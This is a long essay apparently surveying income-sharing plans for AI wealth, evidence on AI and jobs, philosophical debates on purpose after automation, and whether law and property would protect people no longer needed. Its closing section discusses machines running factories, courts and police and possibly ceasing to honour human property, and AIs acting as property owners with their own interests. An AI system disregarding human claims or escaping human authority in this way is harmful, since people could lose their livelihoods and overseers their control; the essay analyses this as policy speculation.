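By late 2026 politicians and AI companies had proposed several ways to share the income from AI. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would give a public fund half of every AI company with more than $200 million in annual sales, a stake he values at $7 trillion. Fortune (2026) reports that the president would nominate seven commissioners to represent the public, subject to Senate confirmation. The fund couldn't sell its shares, according to Roll Call (2026), and the bill would authorise Congress to pay out 5% of their average market value each year. That is $350 billion, or about $1,045 a person by Columbia Gorge News's calculation.

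Diamandis calculates that paying every American adult $10,000 a year would cost $2.7 trillion. At the same 5% payout, the fund would have to be worth $54 trillion. To reach that, AI companies would have to become nearly eight times as valuable, or the government would have to own many other assets as well.

*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Senator Bernie Sanders's office, adds that the companies rather than the government would bear the losses if share prices fell. The government would have paid nothing for the shares, but people who relied on the dividend would receive less.

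Altman has discussed a smaller stake. Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* that, under his proposal, leading AI companies would each give 5% of their equity to a US fund. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that the companies want protection from regulation, Chinese competition and their own trouble making a profit. A government that relied on AI dividends would have a reason to protect the companies that paid them.

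Some plans don't depend on Congress. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) commits 5% of the company's shares to a fund, if stockholders approve. The board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by 50% above a baseline. The fund might pay some groups of people directly. Musk has promised one share of SpaceX to every American child. Diamandis values the two pledges at $85.5 billion in total, which is about two days of US wages and benefits, or a one-time payment of $317 per adult.

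Altman has also suggested giving people a share of AI's computing power instead of a salary, according to the Bahraini newspaper Al-Bilad (2026). The Decoder reports that OpenAI's proposals include higher taxes on capital gains and "taxes related to automated labor", partly to keep Social Security and healthcare funded.

| Mechanism | Who pays | Who decides | What a recipient can do if payment stops |
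|---|---|---|---|
| Basic income | Companies and investors in Amodei's version, the Treasury in Musk's | The legislature | Vote, protest, or sue if the law still promises the money |
| Public wealth fund | Shareholders of AI companies, in Sanders's version | Congress and the fund's commissioners | Vote or protest, but not sell a share of the fund |
| Company fund | The company's shareholders | The company's board | Appeal to the company or the public |
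| Personal investment account | Donors or the government | The account holder, within the withdrawal rules | Sell the shares |
| Share of compute | Owners of data centres | The recipient, while the operator honours the claim | Sue or protest, or lease the compute to someone else if only the buyer has stopped paying |
| Taxes on AI that fund public services | AI companies and their owners | The legislature | Vote or protest |

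A legislature can shrink a payment without abolishing it. Alaska has paid residents a dividend from its oil fund for decades, and its legislature sets the amount each year. According to the text of Sanders's bill, the dividend fell from $3,284 in 2022 to $1,000 in 2025. Alaskans could vote against the legislators responsible, and most residents also had wages or pensions to live on. People with no other income could vote too, but a similar cut would harm them much more.

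Vice President J. D. Vance has said that President Trump supports a public stake in AI companies but prefers "pre-distribution" to handing out cash, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders files bill proposing 50% public ownership of US AI firms*. Personal ownership gives people more control than a yearly payment does, because an owner doesn't need the legislature to approve her income every year. But she can also sell her shares, spend the money and have nothing left. Trammell and Patel suggest that governments might therefore have to limit how quickly people could spend their assets, which would protect them from poverty but take away some of their control.

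## The view that people would still be needed

Dividends and state payments could support people who had nothing to offer in return, but some writers expect people to stay useful even beside machines that outperform them. They give three reasons: institutions change slowly, buyers value some things because a person made them, and people will insist on keeping authority over goals and on having someone to hold accountable. These reasons support different conclusions. Slow institutions would keep people in work for a time, while the preference for things made by people could last as long as people do. People might be able to keep authority just by voting, without having jobs.

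### How long slow institutions would protect people

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. But they argue that its effects on society will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. AI may speed up drug discovery, for example, but clinical trials will still take years because of regulation and safety risks.

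A simple calculation shows how much one slow stage can matter. If machines speed up a fraction *p* of a process by a factor *s*, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*),

which computer scientists call Amdahl's law. Imagine a drug that takes ten years to develop, three for discovery and seven for trials. Making discovery 100 times faster would cut it to 11 days, but the drug would still take just over seven years, so the whole process would be only 1.4 times faster. Even instant discovery would barely improve on that.

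In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet and argue that safety-critical fields adopt inventions decades late. The economist Tyler Cowen also uses electricity as a guide. In *Human Life in a Post-AGI World* (2026), a talk at Google DeepMind, he said the United States took 40 years to distribute electricity well. He expects AI to take less time, but much longer than the year or two that some people he knows at Anthropic have in mind.

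Cowen thinks people will have to rebuild nearly every institution, which will keep them very busy. He expects many to collect data that AI systems lack, work that could become the largest sector after healthcare. Others would take part in experiments, since regulators would want drugs tested on people even if they trusted a simulation. Americans and Britons might move abroad to help other countries adopt AI in ways that local people accept.

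All this could delay the end of the need for human work without preventing it. A delay of 40 years would be very valuable, because most people now in work would reach retirement and governments would have time to prepare. But people who started work at the end of the delay would face the same machines. Cowen accepts that the data might eventually run out, and Kapoor and colleagues want to remove bottlenecks where they can, for instance by testing drugs in simulations. The incentive to remove them also grows as machines improve, because once discovery takes 11 days, nearly all the remaining delay is in the trials.

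New organisations might also avoid the delay by hiring hardly anyone. Cowen describes a job advertisement from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, for one person to do the work of a whole think tank with AI agents. If that worked, older think tanks could lose their donors well before they finished reorganising, which could take 20 years. Governments could protect existing jobs, but Cowen doubts they could keep a more productive technology out for long, partly because AI can do the work from another country.

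### Work that buyers want a person to do

The technology analyst Ben Thompson argues in Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition* (January 2026) that people will continue to prefer other people. Farming employed 81% of Americans in 1810 and about 1% two centuries later, and the jobs that replaced it included many nobody had imagined, such as his own as a podcaster. He expects new kinds of jobs to keep appearing because "humans will still want humans". He argues that cheap AI art should make human art more valuable, and that nobody will impress a potential partner with flawless goods that any robot can make.

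Thompson also uses Trammell and Patel's own argument against them. They worry about inequality even in a world that meets everyone's material needs, so they must think people would still compare themselves with others. Thompson replies that if people would still feel envy in such a world, they should also still want other people's company and work, which would give people jobs.

Thompson's evidence is thin. He notes that Sora, OpenAI's app for AI-generated video, had fallen to 59th place in Apple's App Store, behind at least ten social apps built around human posts. But an app can be unpopular for many reasons, and Sora's ranking reflects the quality of AI video at the time. Thompson also seems unsure of his view, since he is encouraging his daughter to pursue art while working hard to build up capital for her.

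Restrepo argues that enough compute could make up for the lack of a human touch. In his model, people may keep their jobs in hospitality and live performance, but only because the compute needed to replace them has more valuable uses.

The disagreement is partly about whether a human provider is one feature of a service or the whole reason people buy it. Suppose a client values an hour with a therapist at $100 for the help and another $80 because the therapist is a person. If the hour costs $120, she comes out $60 ahead. She would be better off with an AI therapist that charged $1 if she valued its help at more than $61, so the AI wouldn't have to be as good as the human. If she cared more about the therapist being a person, the AI's help would have to be worth more to her, but she could still choose it.

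For some other purchases, a better machine doesn't come any closer to supplying what people want. People watch human chess players although computers play far better, and a parent doesn't want a more skilful version of her child's drawing. This is Thompson's best reply to Restrepo. Cowen similarly argues that Taylor Swift's love songs mean more because a woman who has been in love is singing them. The argument depends on buyers knowing who or what they are paying, which could become difficult if machines can imitate people convincingly.

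Even a permanent preference might not support billions of people, and Thompson doesn't estimate how much they would spend on it. His favourite example is podcasting, which could employ few people because one podcaster can entertain a million listeners. Cowen expects fewer intellectuals, each of whom matters more. Care and company could employ many more people, since a carer can attend to only a few others at a time. If everyone bought one hour of another person's attention each day, and half of all people did this work, each worker would have 14 hours of work a week. But people already get most of their company free from friends and family, and courtship is rarely paid work.

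The customers also need money. Two neighbours who pay each other $50 for haircuts have no more to spend on food than they had before. If machines produce the food, energy and housing, workers can afford them only when some of the machines' owners spend money on human work. In an extreme case where 1% of humanity owned all the machines, there would be 99 other people for every owner. To employ half of them, each owner's spending would have to support about 50 jobs, either directly or through the people the owner hired. Wider ownership would make this much easier, but people with a good income from machines would also need a wage less.

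### Authority without understanding

Cowen expects people to spend much of their political lives arguing over who has legitimate authority. He thinks AI will be better at this argument too, but that people won't let it replace them. In his view, governments and AI companies will depend on each other and clash without ever fully settling who is in charge. Francois's claim that people would keep the job of managing machines also assumes that people still make some decisions.

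Choosing a goal often takes no technical skill. A patient can decide whether she would rather live longer or have less pain without knowing how to perform surgery. A machine may predict her choice, but it is still hers to make. Making a person responsible for a decision also gives others someone to sue, dismiss or vote out.

But she needs accurate information to choose well. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* described a test of AI systems on real freelance jobs, one of which included redesigning a bathroom. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its actual 3D model of the room was crude and malformed. A client who looked only at the picture might have approved the design. To catch the problem, she would have had to open the model in the right software and inspect it.

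Checking also becomes less worthwhile as machines improve. A manager who reviews 10,000 plans from an AI might catch half of the bad ones but also misunderstand and reject 5% of the good ones.

| Share of plans that are good | Bad plans she stops | Good plans she stops | How costly a bad plan must be, relative to a lost good one, for her review to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 500 | 450 | 0.9 times |
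| 99% | 50 | 495 | About 10 times |
| 99.9% | 5 | About 500 | About 100 times |

Her judgement is the same in every row. A company would still want her to review plans that could cause a disaster, but it would have more and more reason to tell her to approve any ordinary plan the AI proposed. She would then have formal authority but little influence. The British monarch is in a similar position. A bill still needs royal assent to become law, but no monarch has refused it since 1708.

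People could keep more authority if they could compare advice from several independent AI systems, or knew enough to replace one that served them badly. But even real authority wouldn't necessarily give many people work. A few thousand officials could set goals for a very large economy while everyone else voted every few years.

### Paid work that AI can already do

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known measure of how much commissioned work AI can complete. It uses 240 projects, mostly from freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork, in fields including product design, animation, architecture and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI agent receives the client's brief and files, and human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least equal to the professional's.

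In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. By July 2026, the Center for AI Safety had measured a success rate of 15.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports further improvements in coding, reasoning and vision for the version released in November.

Both better models and better equipment contributed to the rise to 15.8%. In the July tests, agents had more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project, and a second AI that criticised drafts until it approved them. The Center capped spending on Fable 5 at $150 per project, less than the median price of the human work.

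The index covers only part of what people do for pay, because Mazeika and colleagues left out physical labour, projects that require dealing with other people, and work whose results take time to judge. An AI could score perfectly and still fall well short of AGI. The index also doesn't test Thompson's claim, because the judges assess the finished files and not whether a client would care who made them. Still, the rise from 2.5% to 15.8% in less than a year is a good reason not to assume that a job will stay safe because machines fail at it now. It is also hard to tell which jobs are safest, since AI was no less successful in the July results on projects that took people longer.

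In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks from the work of Epoch AI's own staff, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and marked the results by the standards they apply to people. The best models earned 65% of the marks. In a November follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six models met the standard for an employee. An employer who gets two-thirds of a task from a machine still needs somebody to do the rest, so workers may stay necessary until quite late and then quickly stop being needed.

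### Jobs in 2026

Labour statistics come from an economy in which AI still can't do most jobs unaided. They can show how employers respond to partial automation and which workers it affects first, but not whether anyone would hire people after full automation.

So far there is no sign of mass unemployment. The US unemployment rate was 4.03% in November 2026, its lowest since January 2025 (Berger 2026, *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)*). But young people seem to be finding it harder to get started in some occupations. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed 3.5 to 5 million US workers through monthly payroll records and divided occupations into five groups by exposure to AI. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's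 employment in the exposed groups was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81).

Experienced workers had no comparable gap. Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them, and the losses were concentrated where AI does tasks in place of people. This suggests that slow change protects people who already have jobs better than people looking for their first one.

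Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. Some of the differences between occupations began before ChatGPT, the gap shrinks when they account for education, and it is larger in their payroll data than in national surveys. A policy brief from SIEPR, a Stanford economics institute, says other researchers have found similar effects on hiring in the US and Britain.

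Stages of work that AI doesn't speed up may also limit how quickly it reduces the need for staff. In a software company where coding was a third of the work, tripling the speed of coding would make releases only about 1.3 times as frequent, because designing, testing and approving programs would take as long as before. But AI companies are trying to automate those stages too.

Partial automation can also increase demand for people. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier* (2026), a study with Upwork, found that freelance projects related to AI had larger budgets and involved more hours. Both companies benefit from that finding, and clients who ask for AI work may have bigger projects anyway. *A Yale economist says AGI won’t automate most jobs* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that construction workers building data centres earn about $81,800 a year on average, roughly 32% more than those on other sites,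 and that some electricians make $260,000. Their higher pay resembles the scarcity premium in Restrepo's model, which disappears once machines can do the work.

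## The view that purpose would be lost, and the view that it would be remade

During the Great Depression, the economist John Maynard Keynes considered a milder version of a future in which machines are safe, everyone has plenty, and nobody needs anyone else's work. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), he predicted that living standards in advanced countries would rise four- to eightfold within a century, which requires growth of only 1.4–2.1% a year. People would then have solved the "economic problem", the struggle to get enough to live on, and their permanent problem would be how to use their freedom well.

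Keynes expected many people to find life hard without the struggle for subsistence, because he thought evolution had shaped human instincts for it. He thought losing it might cause a general "nervous breakdown", as it already had on a small scale among well-off men's wives, who no longer had to cook, clean or mend but could find nothing they enjoyed more. He thought a 15-hour working week might be enough to keep people contented for a long while. He also hoped that people would learn to enjoy the present, rather than always valuing what they do for its distant results.

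Keynes was wrong about working hours. Cowen points out that even Germans work 30 or more hours a week, and people have taken much of their extra leisure as longer retirement. In *The path to utopia* (2024), a Clearer Thinking podcast interview, Bostrom attributes the long hours partly to positional goods, which people value for rank or exclusiveness. Two billionaires can't both own the world's longest yacht, however much the economy grows. But this history is a poor guide to superintelligence, because people kept working so they could buy more, whereas someone whom machines outperformed at everything could want a longer yacht and have no way to earn the money for it.

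### Shallow and deep redundancy

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) asks what people would live for in a "post-instrumental" world, where no practical purpose requires human effort. Hammerton (2024) explains in a review of the book that Bostrom distinguishes two kinds of redundancy. Shallow redundancy is the end of paid work. Bostrom thinks people could cope with it by developing a culture of leisure that taught them to enjoy art, sport, nature, food and conversation. Deep redundancy is harder to cope with, because machines would also remove the need for people to do things for themselves and their families.

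A woman who delivers letters on foot and goes running in the evenings has several reasons to be on her feet, and she would lose them at different times.

| Her reason | When machines do all paid work | When machines can supply any result directly |
|---|---|---|
| To earn a living | Gone | Gone |
| To stay fit | Remains | Gone, because tiny robots condition her muscles while she sleeps |
| To feel calmer | Remains | Gone, because a safe drug works better |
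| To see the friend she runs with | Remains | Remains, though they could meet on a sofa |
| To finish a marathon on her own legs | Remains | Remains, because being carried to the finish wouldn't count |

Under shallow redundancy she loses her job and has more time to run, while under deep redundancy she can still run but has lost most of her reasons to. According to Arena Magazine's review of the book, Bostrom finds the same pattern in many activities that people think they value for their own sake. Learning would lose much of its point if a machine could edit knowledge straight into the brain. Even looking after one's own children might become hard to justify. The Independent quotes Bostrom's suggestion that you might be "slightly harming your child whenever you indulged in some DIY parenting", because a machine would do it better.

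Some of this is probably a long way off. In *Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom* (Bi, 2025), Bostrom says that installing a skill directly would mean reading billions or trillions of connections between brain cells, working out what they encode, and changing them without damaging anything else. He thinks this is a task for mature superintelligence, and that until then people will have to go on reading, thinking and talking. People could therefore spend a long time without jobs but with plenty of things still worth doing for themselves. Companionship may be under threat sooner. Spencer Greenberg, who hosts Clearer Thinking, said a friend still preferred discussing her problems with him rather than with an AI, but that this wasn't true of all her friends.

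### What Bostrom would put in its place

Bostrom compares practical needs, such as paying the rent and brushing one's teeth, to an insect's exoskeleton because they give a life its shape. Without them, people might become what he calls contented pleasure blobs. In the Clearer Thinking interview, he responds by starting with pleasure, which he thinks people dismiss too quickly, and adding other goods. People could take pleasure in beauty or in understanding something true. They could also give themselves artificial purposes, as golfers do when they decide to get a ball into 18 holes using only a club. The restriction has to be part of the goal, because otherwise the golfer could ask a machine to place the ball in each hole.

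For anyone who finds such purposes fake, Bostrom suggests some that come from other people. If a friend you care about wants you to do something yourself, you have a real reason to do it, and no machine can do it for you. Scott Alexander, reviewing the book on Astral Codex Ten, finds the simplest version gimmicky. In it, one person pledges to be sad unless another climbs Everest, so that the climber has someone to save. Greenberg's more ordinary example is a wedding speech, since the couple would be disappointed if the speaker had an AI write it. Bostrom also mentions traditions, because a family that sent robots to perform its rituals would not be keeping them up.

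He expects people to notice many more such reasons once urgent problems are gone, just as stars become visible after sunset. These "quiet values" might include honouring one's ancestors or giving one's life a beautiful shape.

Alexander doubts that even sport would survive such a world. A weightlifting contest would have little suspense if a computer could predict from each lifter's genes and training exactly how much she would ever lift. If people had robot bodies, the richest competitor could buy the best one and win. These are good objections to contests, but they matter less to someone like the woman in the example, who already knows she won't win the marathon and wants to find out how it feels to finish.

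Alexander is more interested in Bostrom's passing suggestion of zones where the machines don't help, so that a climber who fell could die. He asks what should happen if she changed her mind at the bottom of a crevasse and shouted for help. If someone would rescue her, the danger isn't quite real. If nobody would, a society that could easily save her would be letting her die to make climbing more meaningful.

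### Discovery and achievement

In *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life*, the philosopher Harvey Lederman (2025) writes that about once a week since the release of ChatGPT, he has felt dread at the idea of everyone losing their job. He asks whether this dread is justified, and starts with discovery. He grew up admiring polar explorers such as Roald Amundsen, who reached the South Pole in December 1911, and Robert Falcon Scott, who arrived a month later to find Amundsen's flag. Nobody else can be the first to reach it. If machines also make all the remaining intellectual discoveries, people will no longer be able to devote their lives to discovery.

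He eventually rejects this argument because he thinks discoveries matter for what they bring about. If it turned out that an alien had discovered penicillin thousands of years before Alexander Fleming, Fleming's life would be no worse, because he would still be the one who relieved human suffering.

This shows that being first isn't what matters. But if the alien had been about to give penicillin to every hospital on the day Fleming found it, Fleming's patients would have lived without his discovery, and it is much less clear that his life would have been just as good. Superintelligence would put human scientists in the position Fleming has in this second case.

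Lederman therefore turns to service, meaning work that meets other people's important needs. He finds the case for it in *R.U.R.*, the 1920 play by Karel Čapek that introduced the modern use of the word "robot". In the play, the manager of a robot factory promises an end to poverty and toil, and his engineer answers that there was something good in service. Lederman reads the young Karl Marx's notebooks of 1844 as making a stronger claim, that people become fully human by producing what others need and so could never become fully human in a world without needs.

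Lederman agrees that the end of service would be a loss, but he doesn't think it would make the world worse overall. He argues that most work is bad and that many people are glad to leave it. Luo Huazhang, for example, a former factory worker in Sichuan, cycled to Tibet and back, took up reading philosophy, and in 2021 wrote a post praising "lying flat" that became very popular with overworked young Chinese people. Lederman also sees something narcissistic in regretting the end of disease because it takes away one's chance to be a hero.

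He is surely right that nobody should want the disease back. But a doctor could be glad her patients were well and still have lost something herself, as a soldier can be glad a war is over and still miss the people she fought beside.

The philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm worry about a loss that would begin long before full automation. In *Automation, work and the achievement gap* (2020), they argue that achievement is a large part of what makes work meaningful, and that AI opens "achievement gaps", in which something good happens but nobody can take much credit. For example, a doctor who approves an AI's correct diagnosis, which she could never have reached herself, can be happy for her patient but can't take much pride in the diagnosis. Achievement gaps are the reverse of responsibility gaps, in which a machine causes harm and nobody seems to be to blame.

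*The achievement gap thesis reconsidered* (Scripter, 2024) argues that the thesis is ambiguous. Its weak version is only that automation may open such gaps, which is hard to deny. But a gap in one task doesn't prevent achievement in others. The doctor might take pride in persuading a frightened patient to accept treatment, at least until a machine could do that better too.

### Games

In *Automation and Utopia*, which Lederman quotes, Danaher argues that work is bad for most people most of the time and that society should hurry to make it obsolete. Part of his plan for life after work comes from the philosopher Bernard Suits. In *The Grasshopper*, Suits (1978) defines playing a game as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles, and argues that games are central to any utopia.

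The goal in golf is to get a ball into a hole, which can be described without mentioning golf. The rules forbid the easiest ways of doing this, and the player accepts them because she wants the challenge. A mountaineer would refuse a helicopter ride to the summit for the same reason, as New Statesman (2019) notes in discussing Suits. Suits writes that outside games, adding obstacles for no reason would be irrational (quoted in The Marginalian, 2026).

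Under Suits's definition, someone who climbs the stairs because the lift is broken isn't playing a game, but someone who ignores a working lift because she enjoys the climb is. In a post-instrumental world, there would always be an easier way to get things done. Danaher therefore acknowledges in the blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2018) that, in a sense, everything people did there would count as a game. The claim that games could fill people's lives then becomes less informative. Building a house by hand and playing noughts and crosses would both qualify, and Suits's definition alone doesn't explain why one would be a better way to spend a year.

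The blog also discusses an objection by the philosopher Christopher Yorke, who argues that Suits's utopia makes no sense unless we have a clear idea of the games people would play in it, and that we have none. This standard is too strict. People in 1900 could have understood the prediction that people would invent new games and enjoy them, even though nobody then could have described a modern video game.

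Jason Polak, a reader of Lederman's essay, made a more serious objection. He thinks most people need to accomplish something beyond games, and that only sheltered academics imagine otherwise. Lederman answered that academics may be worse than most at living without work, because they love their jobs. He prefers the term "artificial projects" to "games", and counts the race to the South Pole as one. Scott died on the way back from the Pole, so an artificial project can be serious to the person who takes it on. In 1911 skis were about the best way to get there, but visitors now fly most of the way and ski the last stretch by choice.

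### Being this person

Even a machine that outperformed a person at every task could not be that person. Bi asked Bostrom about a machine that was better than a parent at every part of raising a child. Bostrom answered that relationships are among the more likely places for purpose to survive. Even if a robot replaced a parent so perfectly that nobody noticed, something would be lost, because the child would no longer have a relationship with that parent.

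This protects the role of a parent better than it protects a parent's tasks. A father who read bedtime stories less well than a machine would do his child little harm, and the child might prefer him anyway. But it would be gravely wrong for him to insist on treating the child's leukaemia himself. Lederman similarly suggests that everyday care mostly meets small needs, so the good of looking after one another might outweigh the harm of doing it less well than a robot.

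Purpose of this kind depends on being wanted. Bostrom expects some AI companions to become better company than most people, just as some people are better company than others. Greenberg said it would matter a great deal to him whether such a companion was conscious. Bostrom replied that people might stop wondering about that once they were used to AI companions. If Bostrom is right, a popular person or a loving parent would still have plenty of purpose, but a lonely person might lose theirs if the few people who still called turned to AI companions instead.

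*Meaning after an AI eucatastrophe* (Chapman, 2026) argues that pessimists are wrong to look for meaning in the future, because it exists only in the present and looking ahead keeps people from seeing what is in front of them. Chapman thinks that if superintelligence left people nothing to hope for, it might even help them see it. He says that meanings fade all the time, as those of old love affairs and political disputes do, and that new ones replace them. He also thinks that work is meaningful only for a minority, and that many others mostly like the company, which they could have without the tedium in an improved version of village life.

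Polls about AI and jobs don't necessarily contradict him about work, because they don't measure how many people find their work meaningful. *Curing cancer won't redeem AI* (Teslo, 2026) cites a survey of nearly 52,000 Americans in which 64% said they were worried about losing jobs to AI, the most common fear in every state. In another poll, Americans overwhelmingly preferred new, well-paid jobs to income support. Teslo concludes that people fear losing status, control and a place in society as well as pay. But someone who found her job pointless might also prefer it to a payment that politicians could cut.

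Chapman's view fits some purposes better than others. A walk with a friend is worth having for its own sake, but a researcher who spends years looking for a cure for her sister's illness doesn't value each day in the laboratory that way. If a machine found the cure tomorrow, she would be overjoyed, but she would need to find something else to do.

### Worth without output

Religious thought offers another reason to value work that a machine could do. Pope Leo XIV devoted his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), to protecting the human person in the age of AI. In the Catholic tradition behind it, work gets its value mainly from the person doing it and only secondarily from the product, as John Paul II argued in a 1981 encyclical on labour. On this view, a monk who bakes bread as part of a life of prayer loses nothing important when a factory bakes a better loaf.

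In the same tradition, work is a way for people to support their families and contribute to society, so mass unemployment would still be a concern. Lederman quotes Leo's warning about AI's threats to "human dignity, labor and justice". In this view, a person who lost her job would keep all her dignity but lose one of the main ways of living it out.

The philosopher Shannon Vallor objects to measuring people by output at all. At a conference in September 2023, she asked the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio how a machine without self-reflection, empathy or moral intelligence could become "superhuman" just by solving problems faster. Vallor argues in *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think* (2024) that calling AI "superhuman" devalues human agency and hides what people care about in being human.

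Her objection to the measure doesn't depend on what machines can do. A newborn baby produces nothing and matters as much as anyone. So the objection still applies though AI has become much more capable since 2024, and even if her description of AI as a tool that is "dark inside" doesn't fit every future system. It is a good answer to somebody who fears that superintelligence would make people worthless. It helps less with the problem that worried Keynes, because a person can be sure of her worth and still not know what to do with her time.

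### A difference that nothing else would have made

Much of the disagreement is about whether purpose requires a person's effort to achieve something that wouldn't have happened without it. For example, a village's only baker might add 100 loaves a day to the village's supply, but her work would add none if a machine would bake the same 100 whenever she didn't.

Many people make a smaller difference than they might think, even now. If a good teacher resigned, her school would probably hire another who was nearly as good. Few people would say her work was therefore pointless. However, the new teacher would have to leave another job, so the people who relied on her there would lose her help. A machine could replace the first teacher while taking much less away from others. In Restrepo's model, that loss never quite reaches zero, because compute always has other uses, but it becomes vanishingly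 small relative to everything else the economy produces.

The philosopher Thaddeus Metz holds that a meaningful life has to be oriented towards the good in a way that produces value. According to Hammerton, Bostrom accepts that people in deep utopia would not meet this requirement, and asks why loving and appreciating the good around them wouldn't be enough.

Bostrom may be conceding too much. If a swimmer pulls a drowning boy from a lake while a rescue drone hovers overhead, ready to act a second later, she saves him even though he would have lived without her. People can therefore produce value even when a machine would otherwise have produced it. But they have a good excuse for doing so only when others lose little by it. If the drone were safer, the swimmer ought to let it rescue the boy.

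The same test gives different results for other activities.

| Activity | What a machine could do instead | Difference made by the person's own effort |
|---|---|---|
| Working through a theorem that a machine has already proved | Explain the proof | None to mathematics, but she comes to understand it |
| Baking bread for a neighbour | Bake a better loaf | None to his diet, but some to the friendship if he cares who baked it |
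| Running a marathon | Carry her to the finish | All of it, because only she can run her own race |
| Taking part in a family ritual | Perform the same movements | All of it, if the ritual calls for a member of the family |
| Treating a sick child | Treat the child more safely | A harmful one |

The marathon and the ritual pass even the strictest version of the test because the goal includes who does it, so people could still pursue them after superintelligence. They would lose the chance to make the world better for others in ways that don't depend on who acts, such as curing a disease or ending a famine. Those who think purpose can come from goals like the marathon have little to fear from a safe and generous superintelligence, but those who think a good life has to include helping others in these ways can expect a real loss. The loss would be greatest for people who now devote their lives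 to helping strangers.

That loss of purpose might still be worth accepting. Hardly anyone would bring back smallpox to give doctors a purpose, so the benefit to patients outweighs the doctors' loss. It is harder to say whether the doctors' own lives would be better or worse. Hammerton criticizes Bostrom for suggesting that rich experiences could make up for missing meaning without explaining how to weigh the two.

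Cowen expects people alive today to face a "surfeit of meaning" rather than idleness as they rebuild their institutions around AI, with so much at stake that it exhausts them. At 64, he doesn't expect to see the extra leisure unless AI lengthens his life a lot. His forecast covers a period in which human effort still matters, so it is compatible with everything Bostrom says about the period after it. Cowen may be too quick to treat drama as meaning. A worker who has to relearn her job every three months will be busy, but she may not find the effort worthwhile.

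A common reply to worries about work is that people can find the same goods in other, often better, activities. *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?* (Scripter, 2026) considers the existential problems that could still arise during the transition. Lederman already feels grief at the thought of a world without needed work. He compares it to the grief of people in his wife's family's valley in the Italian Alps, where the young no longer speak the old dialects, which have words for every stage of preparing a chestnut. Even the old people don't want to go back fifty years, to a time when they couldn't be sure of a meal, but they have still lost something. Lederman expects the next generation to know how to live in a world without needed work, but he isn't sure that he could, because he was brought up to be proud of being useful. He writes that the core of his dread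 is the fear that a superintelligence's work would be as alien to him as ours is to a cockroach, whereas today he understands enough of humanity's work in science and art to feel part of it.

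## Would law and property protect people who are no longer needed?

A woman who lives on dividends from a robot factory gets them only as long as the factory's managers pay them or a court forces the managers to. Today the managers and judges are people, who want the courts to protect their own wages and houses too. If machines ran the factory, the courts and the police, the value of her shares would depend on whether the machines had a reason to honour them. If they did, a small holding might keep her in comfort, but otherwise she would be destitute, however many shares she owned. Pensions, and any tax meant to support people without wages, would depend on the machines in the same way.

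### A country to retire in

The economist Robin Hanson (2009), in *Prefer Law To Values*, compares living among far more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. A retiree has few skills to offer, so she mostly needs neighbours who are law-abiding enough to respect her property. Their values hardly matter to her if they get what they want by trading. In *Chalmers Reply #2*, Hanson answers the philosopher David Chalmers, who ideally wanted proof that AI would always have benign values. Hanson thinks it would be easier and safer to enforce contracts in which older generations pay younger ones to keep certain loyalties.

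The law protects people much better when their neighbours live under it too. A British retiree who buys a house in Sydney owns it on much the same terms as the Australians next door, who would be alarmed if the government took it. Her British state pension is less secure, because pensioners in Britain lose nothing if hers stops rising. Britain raises state pensions every year for people at home but not for those who have moved to Australia or Canada, and the European Court of Human Rights upheld this policy in 2010.

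Dwarkesh Patel also compares people after AGI with pensioners. By his estimate, about 20% of a six-figure American salary goes to old people. Few workers would give that much to strangers by choice, but paying is easier than breaking the law or emigrating. Workers might well leave if the tax were 99%, or if the law didn't let them work at all. Patel therefore wants to give AIs a stake in existing law and keep the legal burdens on them modest. He thinks people can do this because they start out owning nearly everything, including the compute.

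A reader of his post objected that groups without economic power rarely keep political power. But groups that lose political power sometimes keep their property. The British House of Lords lost its power to block most laws in 1911, yet the Duke of Westminster's family still owns much of Mayfair and Belgravia. Inheritance taxes forced many other aristocrats to sell their land, but no government seized it all, perhaps because millions of voters also owned homes and savings.

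### The fear of being next

Guive Assadi's *The case for AI property rights* builds its argument on the fear that seizing one group's property would put everyone else's at risk. Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI labs. He asks why the other 49 American states don't seize the property in Alaska, which is worth about $1 trillion, or roughly $3,000 for every other American. They have enough votes to amend the Constitution and would easily win a war. He thinks they hold back mainly because a seizure would make everyone else wonder who was next, and people who expect to lose their property stop working and investing. His example is Soviet Russia between 1918 and 1921, where the economy collapsed after the Bolsheviks nationalised industry and requisitioned crops, although a civil war was also under way.

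Assadi expects AIs that owned property to reason in the same way. Suppose an AI has saved $1 million from its wages. Ten years later, newer models do its work better, and it lives on its investments as people do. If AIs have already agreed that property can be taken from anyone who does no useful work, it will have no defence. It therefore has a reason to protect human owners now, even if it doesn't like people or need anything from them.

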